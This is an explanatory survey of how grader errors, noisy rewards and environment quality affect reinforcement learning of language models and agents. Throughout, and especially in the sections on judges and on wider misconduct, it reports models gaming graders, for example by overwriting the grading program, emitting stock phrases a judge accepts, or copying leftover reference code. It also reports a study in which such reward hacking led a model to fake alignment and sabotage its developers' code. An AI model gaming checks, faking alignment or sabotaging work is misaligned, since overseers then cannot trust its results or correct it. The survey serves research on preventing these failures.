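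Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the negative result applies to them, at least approximately. It rules out a safety guarantee for practically any simplified grader. It doesn't predict how often training goes wrong, and Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. They recommend limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a trained model before using it.

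*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the condition too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a minimum for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a version of this definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By that standard, a run that goes from 5% to 83.3% right has not failed, even though one answer in six is wrong and passes. The "python" run has failed, because the model ended below its starting level. Developers who need reliable answers may want to set the minimum above the starting model's level.

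### Incomplete contracts and inferred intentions

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates reward specification to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can observe only in part. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell draw on earlier work that compares rewards with incomplete contracts, which cannot state what should happen in every situation. Contracts have gaps because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of everything and writing it down takes a lot of work. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, since designers make mistakes, some things are hard to measure, and engineering time is expensive.

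The comparison explains why more careful drafting has limits, but gaps are filled differently in employment than in training. A human assistant given Ana's request would know, without being told, not to move a doctor's appointment. In a dispute, a court could ask what the parties had meant. The training algorithm receives only the score. Any sense of what Ana would normally want has to come from the model's earlier training, and the updates can weaken that sense if ignoring it raises the score.

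Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to build in some of this interpretation. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, assuming that the designer chose a reward that works well in the situations they had in mind. In other situations, many intentions would fit the same written reward, and the agent can act cautiously where those intentions conflict. If the designer tested only calendars with free slots, the agent has no information about whether to delete appointments, so it should leave them alone. The method needs a set of possible intentions that includes the real one. GRPO does not infer the designer's intent and uses each score as given.

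### Can everything that can be verified be trained?

The AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy have both argued that AI learns a task more easily when the results are easier to verify. The strong form of this claim is that AI will master any solvable task that is easy to verify.

In theory, training still moves in the right direction when a grader randomly rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The main exception is a task the model never solves, because a success rate of zero stays at zero in Rad and colleagues' equation.

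Gupta and Joshi argue that a proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, so somebody still has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem. They are responding to an earlier survey that goes further than Wei and Karpathy, claiming that automatic checks effectively eliminate reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Rubrics have the same limitation. In one training experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge gave a growing share of wrong marks when applying the rubric, while a strong judge did not. Judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge reduces errors in applying the criteria but cannot correct wrong criteria.

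A deeper objection is that some intentions cannot be written as a check. A fifth check would catch the deletion of Chloe's appointment, but it is harder to check whether she minds a meeting late on Thursday, because the answer is not in the environment and may depend on her week. In other work, such as design, people may not know what they want until they see it.

Agents can still be trained on such tasks, as the simulated robot's backflip showed. However, the grader is then a model of people's judgements, and Skalse and colleagues' result implies that it will almost certainly rank some behaviours in the wrong order. They also conclude that a reward for a narrow task is hackable with respect to the broader values of the person who set it.

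The claim is most convincing where the developer wants only a correct answer, as in competition mathematics, which is also where most of the evidence comes from. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, mostly on mathematical tasks. An agent's checks usually cover only part of what the user wants, so the result depends on whether passing them conflicts with the rest. If Ana's agent can easily find a free slot, training on the four checks will mostly give her what she wants. But if deleting an appointment is the easiest way to make room, an agent that gets better at passing the checks will delete more appointments.

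## Training experiments that change the grader

Several teams have tested how much a grader's errors matter by training the same model on the same tasks with different graders. If everything else is equal, any difference between the trained models is due to the grader or chance.

### Weak and strong tests on identical tasks

Most of these experiments add errors to a grader on purpose. Zhang instead used errors already in MBPP, a public dataset of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per exercise, which catch many wrong programs that pass the original tests.

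In July 2026, Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One version used the original tests as its grader, and the other used only the extra tests. Both trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with eight attempts per group and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds.

Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the measure and the criterion before seeing the results. The weak tests would count as harmless if they lowered the score on new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points and if false positives did not become more common during training. Zhang graded both versions with the extra tests on 128 new tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection.

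The version trained on strong tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of false positives did not reliably rise either, so both conditions held. However, training improved both versions by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement, so the weak tests may still have noticeably reduced the benefit of training.

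The version with weak tests scored 8.37 points higher in training because its grader accepted more wrong programs. A developer who relied on that score would have wrongly concluded that the weaker grader produced the better model.

Zhang also checked whether a developer could have predicted where false positives would occur. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. Zhang defined a task's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. Across tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of attempts rewarded in training that were false positives. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Results were similar for two other models.

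| | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False positives on leaky tasks minus those on other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that a review confirmed as wrong programs | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The last row is well below 100% because the extra tests also have faults. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the first model and excluded cases such as those where an extra test rejected correct code. The confirmed share fell from 69% under the first set of rules to 48% (95% interval: 36% to 61%) under the last.

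### Errors the model already made

Zhang concludes that training rewarded mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to exploit the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the task Zhang examined most closely, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Zhang also sampled new programs from the untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent errors. On nine of these tasks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among programs that passed the weak tests as it was after training.

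Training had opportunities to favour the errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted attempt, every accepted attempt was a false positive, so false positives received all of the positive advantage. Because this might have had an effect in a longer run, Zhang trained the two other models for 800 steps, again with a preregistered criterion, and found no growth in the errors. The DeepSeek result is fairly convincing, but the Llama experiment had roughly a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

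The errors probably did little damage because each was specific to one task. A wrong program that passes three tests for one exercise doesn't help on the next, whereas the "python" trick worked on every sum. The result also fits the derivation for persistent errors, in which training raises the probability of right answers and accepted wrong ones by the same factor.

These findings cover small models, short exercises and at most 800 training steps. An agent with a file system and many steps has more ways to pass a check than a model writing one short function. The main experiment could not reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. On the 47 new tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, the first model scored 1.6 points lower with weak tests, but the DeepSeek model scored 1.4 points higher, so it is unclear whether weak tests do harm on such tasks.

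### Code, a judge, or both

Wang and colleagues compared three graders in the tool environments they generated. The first was an LLM judge that read only the record of the attempt. The second was a program that checked the final answer and the changes to the database, then scored the attempt 1 or 0. The third, their standard design, was an LLM judge that read both the record and the program's findings.

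They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on benchmarks outside the training environments: τ²-bench, BFCLv3 (which tests whether a model calls functions correctly), and MCP-Universe (which uses real tool servers).

| Model and grader | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| 4B, judge only | 51.9 | 15.7 | 6.7 |
| 4B, code only | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
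| 4B, both | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| 8B, untrained | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| 8B, judge only | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| 8B, code only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| 8B, both | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B, untrained | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| 14B, judge only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| 14B, code only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| 14B, both | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

The combined grader was best in every comparison except one tie. On τ²-bench, the 14B model's score fell by 5.7 points after training with the judge alone and by 7.2 with the program alone, while training on the same tasks with the combined grader raised it. Differences on MCP-Universe are weaker evidence because a single task is worth about 0.56 points.

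Wang and colleagues attribute the judge's weakness to missing evidence, since it cannot check whether the database changed. The program can check this, but it rejects sound attempts when the environment malfunctions. Part of the combined grader's advantage could also come from partial credit, because it gives 0.1 for a partly completed task while the program gives 0. The comparison has no margins of error for repeated training runs.

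The judge adds about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or about $170 for a 96-step run. Its verdicts can also be inconsistent. When Wang and colleagues had models judge 100 attempts five times each, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict between repetitions on 9.2% of attempts and Qwen3.5 on 23.7%. These figures do not measure how often a consistent verdict was right.

### Random errors in the score

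In theory, random grading errors slow training but don't stop it, as long as correct attempts pass more often than wrong ones. Many experiments support this. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the scores for 40% of the training questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all scores were right. With 50% of the scores reversed, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

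How the errors are spread within a group also matters. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that reversing every score in up to 15% of groups reduced performance by less than 2 points, while reversing the scores of 10% of individual attempts reduced it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's formula may explain why. If all eight attempts in a group are correct and the grader rejects all eight, the scores are still equal, so every advantage is still zero. If it rejects only one, that correct attempt gets an advantage of −2.65.

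False positives also harm training more than false negatives when $J$, the difference between the pass rates of right and wrong attempts, is the same. In the programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, a model trained with an error-free grader scored 20.8. Models trained at $J = 0.3$ scored 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. With a false-positive rate $a$ and a false-negative rate $b$, the corrected score is

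$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

At $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, an accepted attempt counts as 1.5 and a rejected one as −0.17. Right attempts then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) test this correction and another that needs only the false-negative rate. They have to apply both corrections after GRPO compares the scores within a group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the rescaling.

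The second correction was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised the result from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with a grader that rejected right answers in certain formats. With real graders, the corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Errors that repeat

A wrong reference answer makes the grader reject the right answer every time and accept one particular wrong answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most results stayed close to those from training on correct answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, but at 50% a Llama model got worse, and so did Qwen on graph problems.

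Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute that training is robust to such errors. They argue that an earlier study's supposedly wrong reference answers included many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the answers in one such set were correct. When the answers really were wrong, the average loss across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a loss of a few points at low error rates can be interpreted as either robustness or harm. Cai and colleagues' correction did not help with these errors, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

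Models often learn to avoid persistent false negatives. Egashira and colleagues made a grader reject every answer in English, so nearly all right answers scored 0 at first. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model found a way around the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though late, but neither would have suited a user who wanted answers in English.

The team also tested whether occasional use of a faultless grader could undo the harm from false positives. Using it every tenth step was enough when the faulty grader made accuracy level off early, but the team had to use it every second step when the faulty grader caused a collapse. In most cases the model kept using the trick and learned to combine it with right answers.

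LLM judges have similar weaknesses, even when nobody introduces them deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which 94% of the model's outputs became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge passed. Huang and colleagues found that a trained judge was more accurate than fixed rules on a set of existing answers, but the model being trained learned to fool it. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies finds that an error does the most harm when the model can discover and repeat it, even if it is rare at the start.

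### Why random rewards helped some models

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained language models on random scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on correct scores. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random scores.

A random score gives every answer an average advantage of zero, so it should not push the model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping step upsets this balance. Suppose clipping takes effect when a token's probability rises by more than 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach it, because even a probability of 1 is only 11% higher. Clipping therefore limits chance increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so the model does more of what it already tends to do.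 Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code-like steps, which works well on mathematics problems.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. In a study that used a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers argue that the clipping effect is too small to explain the improvement, which they think depends on how strong the model already is. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

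Clay and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on the training tasks. If a model trains only on mathematics and already gives the right answer most of the time, random rewards mostly reinforce right answers. If the tasks cover many subjects, random rewards reinforce many kinds of behaviour, and the model's output becomes more random and less useful.

All these explanations depend on what the model could do before training, which is why the model families differed. In other experiments on graders, a higher benchmark score after training therefore shows that the grader was informative only if the same model gains less from random scores. Results obtained only with Qwen models may not hold for other families.

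### Training against rubrics

Weng and colleagues changed only the grader for a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the prompts, settings and budget fixed. IFEval measures whether responses meet explicit requirements, while WritingBench measures writing quality.

| Grader in training | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Reward model trained on preferences | 56.1 | 58.7 |
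| Overall rating by a judge | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Training with the reward model improved the writing and raised the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, by 4.5 points, but slightly lowered the score on IFEval, another such test. The reward model had ranked existing responses much better than the rubric alone, yet training with the rubric produced the better model overall. How well a grader ranks a fixed set of responses is therefore only a limited guide to how well it will work in training. Adding code checks had its largest effect on IFEval, where explicit requirements matter most.

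A judge can also make more mistakes in applying a rubric as training goes on. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, which used a weak and a strong judge, the weak judge was at first wrong on about 39% of the medical criteria that the model newly got credit for, and later on about 65%.

Other experiments changed the rubric itself. Models scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after training with rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 after training with rubrics based on one. In another experiment, the score fell from 23.4 to 2.9 when researchers reversed the criteria so that the rubric rewarded the opposite of what they wanted, but leaving criteria out did much less harm.

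Models also find some of a judge's biases sooner than others. In one experiment, researchers built eight biases into judges. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to find. A short test run can therefore look safe only because the model has not yet found the bias.

A stronger judge doesn't always detect reward hacking. In another study in the survey, models learned to exploit judges that answered without reasoning first, whatever the judge's size. Training against reasoning judges produced responses that also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality. One such model won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark, so a high benchmark score can also result from reward hacking.

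### Reward hacking and wider misconduct

Benchmarks like these measure how well a model does its tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked at a model's conduct more broadly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat graders, through training on synthetic documents or through its prompt. They then chose coding environments from Anthropic's production training where such cheating was possible, and trained the model on them.

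The model learned to cheat, as the team expected, but it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. When the team used it in Claude Code, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour in chat tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks.

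Three measures worked against the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating the grader is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat and earned rewards for it, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. The grader's errors alone therefore cannot explain the misbehaviour, which seems to depend on whether training presents the cheating as forbidden.

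The study shows what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the team supplied the knowledge of cheating and selected vulnerable environments. Experiments on smaller models suggest that such prior knowledge matters for the first step, learning to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, first trained six models on recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real success collapsed. Without training on recorded solutions, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real success levelled off.

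These results are compatible with Zhang's small gap in test scores, partly because the studies measured different things. Zhang measured whether a model's programs work on new exercises. A model can keep that skill and still become more willing to deceive a user, and tests of Python functions would not detect the change.

The rewarded behaviour also differed. In Zhang's study, the accepted wrong programs read like honest attempts and had little in common, so there was no general habit to reinforce. A model that learns to cheat the grader can reuse the same approach across tasks. Learning to cheat can also sharply lower test scores. In an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026), a model that could overwrite its grading program ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the programming problems.

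Zhang notes that the study of weak tests does not examine whether honest mistakes could lead to wider misconduct. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of false positives the same, varying only whether they are mistakes or deliberate cheating, and then measuring skill and conduct. Switching to a better grader may not remove what a model has learned. Zhang cites work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a model trained with a faultless reward cheated in only 3% of cases but kept the ability to cheat.

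## Training experiments that change the tasks and environments

Developers can also keep their way of grading and change what the agent practises on. They can repair faulty tasks, build more realistic software, or add more tasks and more kinds of task. An agent that trained on Ana's simulated calendar may then do better on new requests in that calendar, in a calendar program it has never seen, or with Ana's real appointments. If it improves only in the simulated calendar, developers must specify every kind of work separately, or agents must learn on the job. Researchers often test agents on new requests and unfamiliar software. The tests closest to real work use live websites and bug reports from real software projects, but a grader still decides what counts as success.

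### Repaired and unrepaired websites

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used a language model to generate 500 websites with 6,842 tasks in six fields, including shopping, banking and health care. They searched each site for a sequence of actions that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks. The average site had 12.4 defects, of which 4.9 blocked a task. Typical defects were a checkout link that led nowhere and an "add to cart" button that did not respond.

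In their repair process, fixed rules check links and database fields, four GPT-4 agents look for contradictions and missing steps, and a repair program corrects what they find. Afterwards, 94.8% of the tasks had a working route. The repair loop is designed to produce working routes, so the success rate of human testers is better evidence, and it rose from 36.9% to 91.4%. With the fixed rules alone, the search found routes for slightly more tasks than before, but the human testers' success rate fell to 27.2%.

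The agent was a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters that chooses among the elements on a page. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 350 sites and tested it on 75 others with different page templates. In some runs the agent earned a reward only for finishing a task. In others it also earned partial credit at each step:

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}] + 0.5\,(\Psi_{k+1} - \Psi_k) - 0.2\,\epsilon_k - 0.01$$

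Here $\Psi$ is the weighted share of the task's intermediate conditions that hold, and $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the site rejects an invalid change to its database. An agent that completes a task in 20 steps, starting from $\Psi = 0$, earns $1 + 0.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$. On a site whose form has no submit button, an agent that did nothing wrong might meet 60% of the conditions, search for the button until it reaches the 40-step limit, and earn $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$.

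The learning curves rose least on unrepaired sites, where partial credit helped only a little. Repaired sites gave better results even without partial credit, and combining repairs with partial credit gave the best. On the 75 new sites, the agent succeeded in 58.7% of attempts with both, and in 42.6% without partial credit. When the team left out only the check for impossible tasks, it succeeded in 38.5%. The team also put single defects back into repaired sites. Missing buttons and unreachable forms did the most harm, while more common defects such as placeholder text did much less.

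These results seem to conflict with the SWE-Gym experiment, in which replacing coding tasks that the model never solved brought no improvement. The amount of wasted training may explain the difference, since each agent here trained for a million steps and nearly twice as many tasks were possible on the repaired sites. The algorithms also differ. GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group scores zero, whereas an agent that earns partial credit and is penalized for each step can learn from an impossible task and may learn the wrong behavior.

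The same agents then attempted three established web benchmarks without further training.

| Training | WebArena, 180 tasks | WebShop, 500 tasks | MiniWoB++, 560 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded runs on generated sites | 11.9% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
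| Reinforcement learning, repaired sites, partial credit | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repairs therefore also helped on sites that the generator had not produced. On WebArena, which has the most realistic sites of the three, the gain from repaired sites without partial credit was only 2.3 points, within the margins of error. The WebArena evaluation also excludes tasks that need a private login, a file upload or information visible only in an image. An agent this small has to learn how websites work from the training sites, so broken sites might mislead it more than they would a large language model, which has already learned what a checkout page should do.

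### Realistic workflows

A model can learn little from a site even when the site works without faults. Pandya and colleagues tested whether models learn more from deep applications, which support their tasks' whole workflows, than from shallow ones. They trained versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on recorded runs in shallow or deep imitations of two websites, then tested the models on the live sites.

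| Live site | Before training | Shallow imitation | Deep imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

The Hugging Face result is more convincing. After deep training, the model also ran out of steps on 9 of the 37 Hugging Face tasks, compared with 15 before. The loss on Allrecipes after shallow training was only a task or two, so it is weak evidence that shallow environments do harm. The shallow imitations also had short, self-contained tasks, while the deep ones had tasks in which early choices affected later steps, so the difference in results could come from the quality of the software, the kind of task, or both. The amounts of training data also differed slightly.

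### More runs or more environments

Pandya and colleagues trained their main model on 21,009 successful runs by GPT-5.4 across all twelve Echoverse applications. On new tasks in those applications, some with versions of two controls it had never seen, its average success rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. The gains were much smaller on two collections of tasks on live public websites, from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web. This is partly because the training applications mostly involve actions behind a login, such as sending a payment, while the live tests mostly involve finding information available to any visitor.

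The team then varied the number of runs and the number of applications separately. With the applications fixed, going from 6,400 to about 20,000 runs kept raising the score on the applications themselves, but WebVoyager hardly changed, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and Online-Mind2Web fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. (These web scores are lower partly because the team ran the tests without a browser service that gets past blocks on automated visitors.) The extra runs apparently taught the model more about software it had already trained on. Adding applications, up to the full twelve, kept improving both the average score on the applications and the WebVoyager score.

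The content of the applications also matters. When the team added an imitation of a code-hosting site to an earlier, smaller training mix, success on live GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. In another experiment, training only on the two applications that drill date pickers and nested search filters raised the model's success on unfamiliar date pickers from 34.0% to 57.3%, so it had learned something more general than particular layouts. The model trained on all twelve applications reached 52.0% on the same test, which suggests that a broad mix can provide less training on one difficult skill. GPT-5.4 scored 94.7% on that test.

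Twelve applications are few compared with the hundreds or thousands that other pipelines generate. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a review by Jiaxin Zhang (2026), describes diminishing returns at that scale. For Agent-World, which builds environments from material on the web, the average score across four areas roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then levelled off. The review reports the same pattern for Agent World Model. This fits the Echoverse result if scores are still rising steeply at twelve applications. But the environments differ so much in size that the number at which gains level off in one project is a poor guide to the number in another.

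Gains on generated tasks can also fail to carry over to human-written ones. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that models trained on the command-line tasks of Endless Terminals improved strongly on new tasks from the same generator. They improved little on the human-written tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 unless they had first learned from recorded runs in the same harness.

### More kinds of task

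*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added whole kinds of task to a single training run, whereas the studies so far add environments within one broad kind of work. It trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model by reinforcement learning alone, without recorded examples. In the first stage, the model practised fixing bugs, operating a terminal and doing office work on 11,086 tasks. The second stage added 10,452 tasks, including a new kind in which the model builds a complete software feature.

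| Benchmark | Closest training tasks | Before | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Anything | Office work, same design as the benchmark | 12.0 | 51.3 | 64.6 |
| Claw-Eval | Office work | 60.2 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal work | 40.5 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixing | 67.4 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| FeatureBench, tests passed | Features, in stage two only | 37.9 | 28.6 | 39.9 |

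The average score over the five benchmarks rose by 16.6 points. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from Claw-Anything, whose tasks most closely resemble the training tasks. The other four benchmarks rose by about 7.6 points on average.

Bug-fixing tasks made up 4,772 of the 11,086 tasks in stage one, more than any other kind, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real reports from software projects, hardly changed. The tasks may still be useful, since the newer Qwen3.8 model's score on the same benchmark rose from 70.2 to 79.0 when the Maco-RL team trained it on all four kinds of task in one stage.

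Practice on related coding tasks did not reliably improve the model's ability to build features, which the stage-one tasks did not cover. After stage one, the share of FeatureBench tests it passed fell by 9.3 points, although the share of features it completed in full rose from 3% to 6%. The share of tests passed recovered after the team added 3,104 feature tasks, but it ended only two points above where it had started.

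Mixing tasks did help on the kinds of task used in training. The team compared a model trained only on office tasks with one trained on office, bug-fixing and terminal tasks, after both had done the same number of office tasks. The mixed model's best score on Claw-Eval was 80.3%, against 76.5% for the office-only model, but it had more training in total. Training was stable when each update included all three kinds of task. When each update used only one kind, the office reward fell to zero at step 25 and the model began to make faulty tool calls.

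New kinds of task can bring new faults. In one early run, the agent had found a leftover copy of the reference code in 42.8% of the rewarded attempts at feature tasks, and the team then removed the copies it had identified. Many of the feature tasks were also too hard, and nearly 83% had no successes in a first test of eight attempts each. The team compared uniform sampling with a method that reserved most attempts for tasks with occasional successes. The second method led to a FeatureBench score 3.1 points higher, but the 95% interval ran from −2.2 to 8.5, so the benefit is uncertain.

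### Outside benchmarks and lost abilities

Zou and colleagues' Cowork-Gym environments include a simulated user who intervenes while the agent works. For instance, the user may read a draft analysis and then replace the source table, and the agent must notice the change and redo its figures. The team first trained three Qwen models on 17,312 recorded runs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on 2,873 of the 64,888 environments.

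The main results come from six benchmarks built by other groups. The average score rose by 8.7 points for the 9-billion-parameter model, 6.4 for the 27-billion one and 4.1 for the 35-billion one. Of the 18 individual scores, 17 improved, and the largest model lost half a point on WildClawBench. The comparison shows that the whole procedure works on unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't include a model trained for equally long on unrepaired or handwritten tasks, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the quality of the environments.

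Some of the skill also carried over to another harness. The team collected its runs in QwenPaw and OpenClaw and tested the smallest model in a third harness, Hermes. The model's pass rate in Hermes rose from 15.5% to 24.5%, a slightly larger gain than in OpenClaw.

Adding more recorded runs did not always help. When the smallest model trained on all the runs that had passed the checks, its score stayed at about 33 on ClawMark, a benchmark in which the state of the services changes over several turns. It scored 40 when it trained on only the 70% of runs that suited it best, so a run that passes the checks can still be a poor training example for a particular model.

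Training on agent tasks can weaken abilities that the tasks do not exercise. To limit this, Zou and colleagues tried on-policy distillation, with a fine-tuned model as the teacher and a copy of the original model as the student. The student attempts the tasks, and at each token, training moves its next-token probabilities $\pi_\theta$ towards the teacher's probabilities $\pi_T$ for the same context by reducing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. The student therefore learns from situations that it reaches itself, instead of copying whole runs by another model.

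On ClawEval, the share of tasks that the student completed in all three attempts rose by 4.5 points, about 80% of the teacher's gain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student scored close to the original model and 4.5 points above its teacher, so fine-tuning had lowered the teacher's score by roughly that much. GPQA-Diamond covers only one of the abilities a developer would want to keep, and does not measure writing or conversation, for example.

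### What reinforcement learning adds to demonstrations

Cowork-Gym's main reported gains come from imitation and reinforcement learning combined. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) measured the effect of each separately on 1,877 generated tasks about failed training jobs on graphics processors. In each task, the model reads the job's settings and logs, names the fault, calculates quantities such as the true batch size, and corrects the settings. A program grades each part.

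The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,200 correct answers, then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) for 60 steps. They also ran the same reinforcement learning on the original model without fine-tuning it first. One test set contained hard new tasks. The other, which they call out-of-distribution, used wordings and fault variants that did not appear in training.

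| Training | Hard tasks | Out-of-distribution tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Sagtani and Garg chose their main comparison before the run and limited it to tasks with calculations or interacting faults. Reinforcement learning added 0.22 points on the hard set (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the out-of-distribution set (0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is detectable but tiny. The out-of-distribution tasks also share a generator and subject with the training tasks, so the gain is not evidence of transfer to another kind of work. Because there was only one training run, the intervals reflect differences between tasks but not random variation between training runs.

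Sagtani and Garg hypothesise that this happened because the fine-tuned model kept making the same mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not mastered, three attempts received identical scores, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. They add that their demonstrations were perfect, which favours fine-tuning, and that longer training could change the result. Their 60 steps amount to about 7,700 attempts, compared with the 5.3 million graded answers behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

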